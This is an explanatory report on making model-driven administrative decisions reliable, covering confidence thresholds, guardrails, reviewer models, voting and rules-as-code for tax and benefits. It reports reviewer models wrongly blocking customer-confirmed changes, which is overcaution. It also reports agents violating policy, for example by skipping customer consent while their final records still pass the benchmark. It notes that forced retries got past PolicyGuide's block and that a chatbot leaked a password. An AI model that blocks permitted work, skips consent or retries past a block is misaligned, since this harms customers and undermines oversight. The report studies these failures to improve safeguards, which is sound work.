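A confidence threshold can't stop an error if the model is as confident in it as in its right answers. In the medical test by Du and colleagues, 5.6% of the answers that Jev gave a probability of 1 were wrong, so even a threshold accepting only those answers would have missed a 5% error target.

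Small changes to a question may not expose a model's confident errors. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini, when it had to answer 532 yes-or-no factual questions, was wrong with at least 80% confidence on 21.1% of them. Okutomi then gave three open models 40 of the questions that GPT-4.1-mini had confidently got wrong and 40 that it had confidently got right, adding slight random noise to the input. The noise shifted each model's internal state about equally for both groups.

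This is weak evidence, because GPT-4.1-mini made the errors and the measurements came from other models. But it is consistent with the errors that Claude Opus 4.6 repeated on every attempt in the spacecraft test.

Allowing GPT-4.1-mini to abstain reduced its confident errors from 21.1% to 2.8% of all questions. But the model then answered only 43% of the questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from 64% to 32%. With a second prompt, which told it to criticize its answer before deciding, the model answered 57% of the questions but made more than twice as many confident errors as with the first.

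#### Missing information

When a benefit claim reaches the model with a page missing, the model's confidence should fall, but often it doesn't. Demir cites an audit of Jev, *Beyond Answer Confidence* (Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, 2026), which found that Jev's confidence can stay high when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer.

Other decision models have the same problem. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) removed the decisive text from documents and left only filler. One version of the model still had an average confidence of 0.83, close to its confidence on complete documents. Another version always gave the same answer when asked about the sentiment of these documents. If its confidence in that answer was high, a confidence threshold would accept the answer every time.

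Rules often give an ordinary word a special meaning, as when a benefit scheme defines "household" in its own way. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested what happens when the model doesn't receive the definition. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one in only about 62% of comparisons, where 50% would be chance. Agreement among ten repeated answers was no better at identifying errors. On common words with a new meaning, stated confidence was no better than chance. When the model had the definition, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well.

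Checking the input is a less expensive way to prevent these failures than raising the threshold. Before calling the model, ordinary software can check that the file has all its pages, that the required fields contain values and that the prompt includes the relevant definitions.

### When the cases change

Every threshold chosen on past cases depends on new cases resembling them. Learn-then-Test states this condition explicitly, and its guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a new rule brings in a different group of claimants. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fitted its confidence correction on one set of trivia questions, applied it to another collection of questions, and notes that the correction has no comparable guarantee after such a change.

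A correction can even worsen calibration on a new task. The decision model Kev-9B has a built-in temperature of 2.30, which its developer fitted on questions with few options. Rafe and Das found that this temperature raised the model's calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377 on intent routing, which had 150 options. Since the model was right 85% of the time, an error that large means its confidence was mostly far too low. A threshold of 0.9 would have sent many correct answers to staff.

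Thresholds don't carry over between models either. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found a calibration error of 2.6% for one decision model, Cygnet, and 26.6% for another, Vega-27B. Vega-27B was right 78% of the time, but its average confidence was 51%.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also reports that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can shift the stated confidence enough to move an answer across a threshold. Option names can have a much larger effect. Rafe and Das swapped only the labels in yes-or-no workflow questions, so that "yes" stood next to the description of "no" and vice versa. Jev changed its choice of description in about half of the cases, compared with about 1% when they repeated a question unchanged. Neutral labels such as "0" and "1" largely avoided the problem.

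#### Cases that fit no option

Rafe and Das also sent the virtual assistant 200 requests that none of its 150 handlers covered. With a threshold chosen to keep errors on ordinary requests near 5%, Jev accepted 92% of the ordinary requests and 31% of the uncovered ones, which were all errors. If uncovered requests made up a tenth of all traffic, the overall selective risk would be about 8%.

Adding an "out of scope" option reduced the share of out-of-scope requests that Jev wrongly accepted to 19.5%, with almost no loss of coverage on ordinary requests. Kev-9B accepted only 1.5% of out-of-scope requests without this option, but it decided just 61% of ordinary ones. *TypedBench* (2026) found that when the correct option was missing, a commercial decision model chose "none of the above" only about half the time. When "none of the above" wasn't offered either, the model was nearly as confident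 as on ordinary questions.

#### Checking the accepted cases

Staff who review only the referred cases learn nothing about errors in the decisions the system made alone. An office therefore needs to draw a random sample of those decisions regularly and have someone decide the cases again, preferably without seeing the model's answer. The sample has to be fairly large. If selective risk has risen from 5% to 8%, a sample of 300 gives a margin of error of about 3 points, which is barely enough to detect the change.

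## Checking answers and actions before they take effect

Cases that the system decides alone can still pass through guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can stop, change or refer its output. The errors a guardrail can catch depend on whether it compares the output with a format, a set of limits, the office's records or the whole conversation.

In an invented example, a shop refunds unwanted goods within 30 days of delivery and faulty goods within a year. It never refunds more than the purchase price, and the customer must confirm the refund first. A customer writes that she has changed her mind about a £40 kettle she received 45 days ago. The shop should refuse, but the model proposes to refund £40, gives the reason as "faulty", and hasn't asked her to confirm.

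### Fixed output formats

The weakest check controls only the form of the answer. The developer writes a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the values each may take. A refund might need an order number, an amount, and a reason, which must be "faulty", "unwanted" or "never arrived".

Constrained decoding forces a model's output to fit the schema by changing the probabilities of the possible next fragments, or tokens. At each step, the software does the following:

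1. It works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema.
2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks the next token from those that remain.

Suppose the model assigns the reason field a 50% probability of "faulty", 30% of "unwanted", and 20% of other text, such as the start of an explanation. After the software excludes the other text, the probabilities rise to 62.5% for "faulty" and 37.5% for "unwanted". The shop's system always receives a reason it can process, but "faulty", the wrong reason, is still more likely.

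#### Effect on accuracy

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that this procedure can't make the right answer less likely, provided that the answer fits the schema and that the prompt and prior reasoning stay the same. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t of the right answer. The chance of producing that answer goes from P to P/(Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T), which is at least P because no Z exceeds 1. In the kettle example, Z is 0.8, so the chance of "unwanted" rises from 30% to 37.5%.

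Their experiments on open models are consistent with the proof. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on a puzzle about joining the last letters of names rose from 86.8% to 89.9% when the software constrained only the final answer.

In other tests, enforcing a format lowered accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the effect of asking for JSON, a common data format, from the effect of enforcing it. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. These results don't contradict the proof, which assumes that the model has already finished reasoning and counts a right answer in the wrong format as an error. Enforcement can lower accuracy if the schema interferes with the reasoning or if the grading accepts badly formatted answers. A developer therefore has to compare accuracy with and without enforcement on the model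 the office will use.

Enforcing a format can also hide errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which tested small models, warns that constraints do harm when they turn visible format failures into valid but wrong decisions. For example, a garbled reply stops the refund system and someone investigates, but a wrong answer of "faulty" goes straight through because it is correctly formatted.

#### Well-formed and wrong

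*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that fit the schema from between 79% and 93% to 100%. It eliminated wrong data types, but the models still made errors in tasks such as making several tool calls in the right order.

Larger models also get the format right more often than the content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and transcripts into a set format. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right and 46.9% of its records matched the reference completely. The scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American"), and most models ran without reasoning. The researchers' own company had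 a model in the test, though it came sixth.

### Limits and records

A range check rejects a negative amount, a refund above the shop's limit or a delivery date in the future. It would catch 4000 written instead of 40.00, but not the kettle refund, because £40 is a plausible amount.

Looking up the order catches more errors. Ordinary software can confirm that the order exists, belongs to this customer, cost £40 and has no earlier refund, and can calculate that the kettle arrived 45 days ago. If the model had given the reason as "unwanted", the 30-day rule would have stopped the refund. But the model gave "faulty", so the one-year limit applies. The refund passes all these checks because only the conversation shows that the customer never reported a fault.

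#### How much code can check

τ²-bench, the customer-service test in which Cao found ambiguous rules, offers a way to measure such checks. An agent receives a written policy and a set of tools. Some tools read records and others change them, for example by cancelling a booking. Another model plays the customer. As in the older τ-bench, some tasks call for a refusal and others for a permitted change. An attempt succeeds if the final records match the reference and the agent meets any further conditions set for the task. There are 50 airline tasks, 114 shop tasks and 114 telecoms tasks.

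In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) sorted the airline policy's 43 requirements by what a checker needs to see. Their catalogue implies that 14 need only the details of the proposed action, 10 more need a record, and 19 need the conversation, for example to check whether the customer agreed to the change. Code without access to the conversation could therefore check at most 24 of the 43.

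The same study also tested ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns the policy into code. ToolGuard checks the details of each proposed change and can look up records, but it doesn't read the conversation. With ToolGuard, the share of airline tasks that GPT-5.4 got right on all four attempts (pass^4) rose from 46% to 52%. But the share fell from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because ToolGuard also blocked legitimate changes. On tasks that required a change, Sonnet's success rate dropped from 50% to 19%.

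### A second model as reviewer

PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues developed, adds a second model as a reviewer. Whenever the agent tries to change a record, the software pauses the action and sends the reviewer the conversation, the full policy and a checklist for that kind of action. The reviewer marks each requirement as met or not met, then lets the action through or blocks it with a short message about what is missing. In the kettle case, such a reviewer could flag that the customer never mentioned a fault and hasn't confirmed the refund.

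With PolicyGuard, pass^4 on the airline tasks rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each case, the reviewer was the same model as the agent.

Most of the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With the reviewer, all three agents handled every one of these correctly on all four attempts, whereas GPT-5.4 and Gemini had managed only 75% without it. On the 26 tasks that required a change, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did not improve, and Sonnet got two more right.

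The reviewer needed access to the conversation. When a version without the checklist also lost that access, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. Using a separate reviewer also helped. GPT-5.4 scored only 50% when it had to check its own proposed actions against the same policy and checklist. A smaller, cheaper reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini, raised the score to 52%.

#### Wrong blocks and missed errors

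On tasks that required a change, PolicyGuard blocked 36% to 55% of attempted changes, depending on the model, compared with 74% to 79% for ToolGuard. Some of these blocks were justified, because an agent may skip a necessary step before making a permitted change.

Others were plainly wrong. One customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini reviewer blocked the change because the reply wasn't the single word "yes". The agent had succeeded at this task four times out of four without the reviewer, but only once with it. In another task, the reviewer required the agent to make a full offer of travel insurance to a customer who had already declined it.

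The checklist may have contributed to the insurance error. GPT-5.4 had written it from the policy, and the researchers found that five of its 48 items were stricter than the policy and that one requirement was missing.

The reviewer also let through actions that a simple lookup would have stopped. In one case, it accepted the agent's statement that a $200 gift card covered a $192 fare difference, and the airline's system then rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. A shop that adds a reviewer should therefore keep checking actions against its records.

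Cost is a minor obstacle, since PolicyGuard added 0.7 to 1.6 cents to an average conversation. The delay was more noticeable, at 13 seconds per task for GPT-5.4 and 45 seconds for Gemini.

### Guiding the whole conversation

A reviewer that acts only when an agent tries to change a record can't correct mistakes in earlier steps. This matters most in the telecoms tasks, where the agent often has to diagnose a fault and talk the customer through fixing it on their own phone. The agent may never change a record itself, so PolicyGuard may have nothing to block.

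Two months later, *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) introduced PolicyGuide, which converts the policy into a map of steps and branches. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model identifies which steps the conversation has completed and gives the agent instructions for what to do next. Software stores the conversation's position on the map between messages. In the kettle example, PolicyGuide would have the agent ask why the customer wants a refund before proposing one.

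The table gives pass^4 with GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker.

| Tasks | Agent alone | With PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop (114) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms (114) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide raised the average score across the three groups of tasks from 42% to 62%, mostly because of gains on the telecoms tasks. The gain of about two points on the shop tasks could be due to chance, and so could PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard on the airline tasks. PolicyGuide was slightly worse than PolicyGuard at airline refusals, scoring 92% against 100%.

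The guide added about 40 cents to an airline conversation, compared with roughly one cent for PolicyGuard, and conversations took more than five times as long as with the agent alone. The added cost and time are easier to justify for a long procedure whose steps must follow a fixed order than for a simple refund.

PolicyGuide also relies on the agent to cooperate. It stops the first unauthorized change after each customer message and sends a correction, but if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. In a stress test, all 13 forced retries succeeded. The guide's advice was also sometimes wrong. It failed in 18 of 160 telecoms attempts, and in 10 of those failures its advice was to transfer the customer to a person although the policy offered a repair.

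#### Violations that the final records don't show

Of those 160 attempts, 142 passed the benchmark's checks, but the agent also completed the required steps in the right order in only 90. The agent alone passed 79 and followed the procedure in 28. The final records can be right even if the agent never asked for the customer's consent.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) relabelled runs on the airline and shop tasks of a later version, τ³-bench. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each run broke any rule in the policy. The majority found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model, and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a sample of 30 runs, the majority matched the judgement two people had agreed on 27 times.

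These counts are a poor guide to how often customers would lose money, because a violation can be as minor as telling a customer something that came from neither the customer nor the records. The rates also shouldn't be applied to stronger models.

Hua and colleagues tested how many of these runs ordinary code could flag from the log of tool calls, and it flagged 20 of GLM's 123. Many rules required the customer's approval, which appeared only in the conversation. The researchers gave the agent a tool that requests approval for an exact action and records the answer as data. With this and other new records, the code flagged 77 of the 123, with no false alarms on the 41 runs without violations. If the customer confirmed with a button, the shop's software could check the confirmation before paying, without a reviewer having to interpret her words.

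### Repeated votes

Several reviewers might miss fewer errors than one. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a method in which n copies of a model vote on each answer. If at least k approve, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, the model that wrote the answer writes a new one, and the copies vote again.

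If each copy approves a given answer with probability a, independently of the others, the answer passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n voters. With five voters and a threshold of three, a wrong refund that each voter approves 10% of the time passes only 0.9% of the time. Adding voters makes that chance shrink exponentially while the cost grows roughly in proportion to their number. This is the basis for the claim that failures fall exponentially with cost.

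Watts and Sokol tested the method on two narrow tasks with old models. In the first, GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer to a mathematics problem 62% of the time when a user insisted on that answer. Using six voters reduced the failure rate to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the second, a chatbot revealed a password in 22% of trials, and voting reduced this to 3.2%. The paper states that four approvals were required, but its formula gives the predictions it reports (15.5% and 2.2%) only if three were required.

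The paper also extrapolates to a failure rate of one in a trillion. By its more cautious estimate, reaching that rate would cost 109 to 160 times as much as an unchecked answer. Experiments with 1,000 accepted answers each are too small to confirm a rate that low.

#### When the voters share an error

The proof depends on the voters approving some safe answer more often than any unsafe one. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible answers is enormous.

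Suppose the kettle's owner had written that it "doesn't work for me". Most copies of a model might take this to mean the kettle is faulty. If each copy wrongly approves the refund 90% of the time, at least three out of five will approve it 99.1% of the time, so the error is more likely to get through a majority vote than a single review.

Suppose that 5% of all wrong refunds are of this kind, and that voters approve the rest only 10% of the time. A single reviewer would miss 14% of wrong refunds, a panel of five deciding by majority would miss about 6%, and even a very large panel would miss 5%. A stricter threshold would help only if the voters approved legitimate refunds more than 90% of the time.

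Copies of one model can all fail together, as copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did on the spacecraft cases, and using different models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models, even when they reasoned more, repeated nearly all of the confident errors that Jev made when scoring work against a rubric. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters disagreed with each other.

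Before adding more votes, an office can run the panel on past cases with known answers and look at the errors that most voters approve. More votes won't remove those errors. A check that uses different evidence, such as a technician's report on the kettle, has a better chance of catching them.

### What a program can enforce exactly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a guardrail program can block everything a policy forbids and nothing it permits if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text breaks it.

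Software can always check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but it cannot correctly determine, for every program, whether that program would ever delete a database. For any program, someone could write a second one that simulates the first and deletes the database once the simulation finishes. A guardrail that always judged the second program correctly would also reveal whether the first ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

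| Policy | Can a program enforce it without error? |
|---|---|
| Block listed phrases | Yes |
| Stop listed actions, if software observes every action and can stop it | Yes |
| Block programs that would perform a harmful action, if each must finish within a number of steps that software can calculate from its text | Yes, by running them in isolation |
| Block programs that would ever perform a harmful action, with no limit on running time | No |
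| Block every false statement of arithmetic and no true one | No |
| Block messages that would lead a recipient to cause harm, if the recipient carries out any program exactly | No |

For the policies marked "no", a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones, and one that allows every permitted output must also allow infinitely many forbidden ones. The operator has to choose between these errors or accept some of both.

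The theorem doesn't show how often such errors occur, and a guardrail can still be accurate on nearly all the outputs it checks in practice. Real models also have a length limit, and for any fixed limit an error-free guardrail exists in principle. But if the policy is undecidable, no general method can build such a guardrail for every limit.

Software can't always predict from a program's code whether it will delete a database, but it can intercept the command to delete it. Similarly, a refund desk's software can stop every refund above the purchase price without error if every payment goes through it and its records are right. The rule about faulty goods is harder to enforce because the shop has never defined which complaints count as a fault, not because of Turing's proof. Until the shop does, a program has no exact rule to enforce.

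## Letting the model read the case and a program decide it

An office whose rules are exact can have a program make the decision, instead of only checking the one the model made. The work then has three steps:

1. The model reads the documents and fills in a fixed set of fields, such as income and number of children.
2. A rules engine applies the rules to those fields and produces the decision.
3. The model may put the decision into words for the claimant.

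Researchers call translating facts or rules from ordinary language into a form that a program can execute "formalization". Facts need formalizing for every new case, but rules only when they change. With hand-written rules, people program the rules and the model only extracts facts, while with model-written rules the model does both.

Governments were programming rules by hand before language models could help, a practice they call "rules as code". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces it to a New Zealand programme that began in 2018. Most of this work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on rules for things such as benefit eligibility and tax calculation.

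### One rule in both designs

Suppose a housing scheme has this invented rule: "A household qualifies if its monthly income is below £1,800, or below £2,200 if a child lives in the home. A household with savings above £16,000 does not qualify." A programmer might write it like this:

```python
def qualifies(income, children, savings):
    limit = 2200 if children > 0 else 1800
    return income < limit and savings <= 16000
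```

A claimant sends a payslip for £1,950 a month, a bank statement showing £3,000, and a letter explaining that her daughter moved back in with her in March. The model reads all three and returns the fields:

```python
income = 1950
children = 1
savings = 3000
```

Because a child lives in the home, the limit is £2,200, and the program grants the claim.

With model-written rules, the model gets the text of the rule and writes the function itself. It may produce the same three lines, or it may produce this:

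```python
def qualifies(income, children, savings):
    if children > 0:
        return income < 2200
    return income < 1800 and savings <= 16000
```

This version runs without an error message and decides the claimant's case correctly. But it would grant support to a family with £50,000 in savings, because the savings limit now applies only to households without children. A test case with a child and large savings would expose the mistake.

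Code that compiles can still be wrong. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) used a model to translate written rules about who may access computer systems into code. Of the policies their tool accepted, 95.3% compiled, but the code passed only 82.2% of positive tests, which normally check that a permitted request goes through.

If the model writes one program for all claims, staff can read and test that program before anyone relies on it, but nobody can realistically review a new program for every claim. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) adds that with a single program, the cost of using the model to apply the rules is the same for 1,000 cases as for 100,000.

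The model can also introduce errors when it writes the letter to the claimant, for example by changing an official term. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports a test on emergency alerts in which a small model, Apertus v1.5 8B, either filled slots in a fixed text or translated the alert freely. The slot-filled alerts kept the official hazard term and all the facts word for word in 99% of cases, compared with 45% for the free translations. An office can likewise use fixed wording for the sentence that states the decision and let the model write only the surrounding text.

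### A misread field

Now suppose the file also contains the claimant's original form from February, which lists no children, and the model takes the number from there. The fields become:

```python
income = 1950
children = 0
savings = 3000
```

The program sets the limit at £1,800 and refuses the claim because the income of £1,950 is above it. It can report that reason, and it will reach the same decision every time it runs on these fields. The fields pass a range check, since many households have no children. The program's answer includes no confidence figure, so any uncertainty in the model's reading of the field is lost unless the system stores it separately.

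The same misreading would not change the decision for a claimant who earned £1,500, because she would qualify under either limit. If a file contains two possible values for a field, the office can run the program with both, and a person needs to check the field only if the decision changes.

### Logic programs for tax

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026; first version August 2025) compared the two designs on SARA, a collection of invented cases under nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. People had already translated every section and case into Prolog, a programming language for stating facts and rules and drawing conclusions from them. The study covered the 100 cases where the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes.

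The researchers tried three methods:

- **Direct calculation:** the model read the statutes and the case and worked out the tax.
- **Model-written rules:** the model read the same texts and wrote a new Prolog program for each case, with both the rules and the facts in it.
- **Hand-written rules:** the model translated only the facts, after seeing correct translations of five similar cases, and Prolog applied the existing rules.

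An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. When a method used Prolog, the system returned no answer if the program failed to run, gave output in the wrong form or took longer than ten seconds. In a stricter version, the model worked on each case twice, and the system returned an answer only if both results agreed.

#### The cost of errors and refusals

Jurayj and colleagues then estimated what each method would cost per case. They counted each refusal as $270, the amount the average American spends on filing a return. For an answer that was too high, they counted the overpayment, and for one that was too low, a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeded both $5,000 and 10% of the tax due. The average over all 100 cases is the price a company would have to charge to cover its customers' losses and refusals without making a profit. It leaves out the cost of running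 the model, which was under $1 per question.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model-written rules | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hand-written rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hand-written rules, two runs | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
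| o3 | Model-written rules | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| o3 | Hand-written rules | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
| o3 | Hand-written rules, two runs | 74 | 8 | 18 | $58.13 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Model-written rules | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 | Hand-written rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 | Hand-written rules, two runs | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

GPT-5 with hand-written rules was cheapest, at $15.78 per case. The paper's discussion attributes this figure to the version with two runs, but its results table lists it under the single run. The arithmetic supports the table, since five refusals in 100 cases cost an average of $13.50 across all cases, leaving $2.28 for errors.

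The second run reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from nine to six, but errors still cost $2.28 per case and the cost of refusals doubled. For GPT-4.1, it cut the cost of errors from about $234 to $2.28. A second run therefore pays for itself when it catches expensive errors. The number of errors is a poor guide to their cost. When calculating directly, o3 made fewer errors than GPT-4.1, but its errors cost about twelve times as much.

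These estimates are rough. A few large errors dominate some of them, so GPT-4.1's estimate of $248 has a margin of error of $342 either way. The formula also assigns no cost to an understatement of $4,000 and leaves out the work of translating the statutes by hand.

o3, which reasons at length before answering, was much better than GPT-4.1 at writing whole programs but slightly worse at translating facts alone. The gap in translating facts was wider between two DeepSeek models. With hand-written rules, the version without long reasoning got 78 cases right and the reasoning version got 40. The researchers suggest that long reasoning may distract a model from the simpler task of imitating example translations.

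### What hand-written rules improve

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between direct answers and hand-written rules with 12 models. All 12 got more tax amounts right when they translated the facts and Prolog calculated the tax. Accuracy rose from 10% to 82% for GPT-4o, but only from 82% to 83% for GPT-5.1.

SARA also has yes-or-no questions about whether a statement follows from the law, and all 12 models did worse on them with Prolog. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 95% to 87%. Nearly all of its loss came from questions that need no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependant. On those, it fell from 92% to 80%. The reasoning is simple enough for a model to do alone, so translating the question into Prolog adds a chance of error, and running the program helps little.

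As in the test by Simpson and colleagues, the reference answers come from the rules that the engine runs, so any remaining errors come from the translation. Claude Opus 4, which scored best with Prolog, still got about 10% of the tax amounts wrong, even though SARA describes each case in a short, clean text. A real file with scanned forms and contradictory letters would probably be harder.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also changed the numbers in the rules and the cases, to see whether models had memorized the public test. On yes-or-no questions with a calculation, GPT-5's direct answers fell from 98% to 73%, while its score with Prolog stayed at 95%. Memorization may not explain all of that fall, because the false amounts in the new questions were only 1% to 5% away from the true ones. When GPT-5 had to calculate the tax itself, the fall was smaller, from 80% to 74%. Even with Prolog, o4-mini's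 score on tax amounts dropped from 85% to 70%.

### Law and Order

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had models write the rules for US tax returns. They worked from the official forms and instructions, which spell out the calculations more concretely than the statutes do. Their method has five steps:

1. Ordinary software lists the boxes on each form and creates an empty function for each one.
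2. The model reads the form and its instructions and writes the code for the boxes that need calculating.
3. The program runs on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package written by volunteers and other programmers, and software compares every box with the expected value.
4. The model rewrites the function for any box that is wrong. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for up to 20 rounds.
5. The researchers freeze the program and run it once on test returns it has never met.

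The test returns come from TaxCalcBench, which Bock and colleagues published. Han and colleagues compared their box-by-box repair with three simpler approaches. In direct calculation, the model filled in the return without writing a program, and in some runs it had web search. In one-pass translation, the model wrote the program once and never corrected it. In self-debugging, the model saw how its program had failed and revised the whole program.

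The table shows the share of returns for tax year 2025 with every checked box right.

| Model | Direct | Direct with web search | One-pass translation | Self-debugging | Box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | – | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
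| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper highlights that its own method scored 100%, compared with 66% for the best direct result. But GPT-6 reached 95% with its first program and 100% with ordinary self-debugging, so most of that gain came from writing a program at all. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 scored 10 to 20 points higher with self-debugging than with box-by-box repair.

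The columns may not cover the same returns. The paper describes 51 test returns, but the direct scores are all consistent with 50 returns and the program scores with 40. This difference can't explain GPT-6's improvement, because even if all 33 returns that it calculated correctly with web search were among the 40, its direct score on those 40 would be only 82.5%.

#### Why translation helps some models more

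An error in a program affects every return that uses the faulty function. In the results for tax year 2024, GPT-5.5's repaired program got 91.4% of boxes right but only 35.3% of returns, largely because it miscalculated the refund line, which made the return wrong for every taxpayer who was due a refund. A model therefore gains little from translation until nearly all of the program's functions are right, after which it gains a lot.

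Skill at writing code seems to matter more here than knowledge of tax. Without web search, GPT-6, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were within two points of each other when they calculated returns directly. When they wrote a program instead, GPT-6 led the other two by at least 40 points on the first attempt.

Models also differ in how well they use feedback. GPT-5.5 often damaged working parts of its program when it revised the whole program, but it improved steadily once the feedback pointed to a single box. The Claude models did better when they were free to revise the whole program. Han and colleagues suspect that training on long coding tasks explains this, though they didn't test it. Qwen 3.6 8B, a small model, improved only from 54.7% of boxes correct to 55.7% after repair, because it usually couldn't fix a faulty function even when the feedback identified it.

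A finished program avoids small calculation errors. When the scoring tolerated small errors, GPT-6's score for answering directly with web search rose from 66% to 78%, while the scores of its programs didn't change.

The ranking of the methods is unstable, however. For tax year 2024, self-debugging scored lower than a single pass for both GPT-6 (86.3% against 100%) and Opus 5.5 (76.5% against 92.2%). For GPT-5.5, self-debugging reached 72.5% and box-by-box repair 35.3%, whereas box-by-box repair did better for 2025. Since one bad function can make most returns wrong, a gap of this size may result from an error on a single line of a form.

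#### What a perfect score leaves untested

Tax rules have branches because a calculation may differ, for example, for married couples or above a certain income. The sample returns used to repair the program covered 44% of its branches, and the test returns covered about 73%. A program can therefore score 100% on the test returns and still contain errors in the branches they don't cover.

Han and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen functions from Opus 5.5's program more thoroughly, using Claude Code, a coding agent, to compare each with the reference version. The agent proved 43 pairs equivalent. For each of the other seven, it found an input on which the two versions gave different results. Opus 5.5's version was wrong in six of these. In the seventh, the reference program was wrong, because it used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

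One of the six was a misread field. On Virginia's state return, a married couple gets an extra exemption if one spouse is at least 65. Opus 5.5's code looked for the spouse's date of birth under the label "SpouseDOB", but the input's label was "SpouseDOB:", with a colon. The program never found the date, so it omitted the exemption for a couple whose only qualifying spouse was born in 1956, and it would do the same for any other couple that qualified only through the spouse's age.

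### Objections to the design

#### Rules with vague terms

Some rules depend on a judgement that nobody has reduced to facts. German insurers, for example, decide whether there are "justified substantial doubts" that a hospital site will perform enough operations of a certain kind. A program that contained only the required number would have refused every site below it. In the four years of decisions that *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* analyses, the share of those sites that were nevertheless entitled to operate rose from 34% to 64%.

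Contracts have a related problem because lawyers read them with assumptions that the text leaves out. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clause that covers information "regardless of the way or form" of its disclosure. A reader would take this to include spoken information, but in strict logic it does so only if someone adds the premise that speech is a way or form of disclosure.

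Five models translated clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic and passed the result to a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. For four of the models, this was less accurate than asking the model directly. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved, from 63% to 75%. Some translations contained premises with no basis in the contract, and the solver then drew logically valid conclusions from them.

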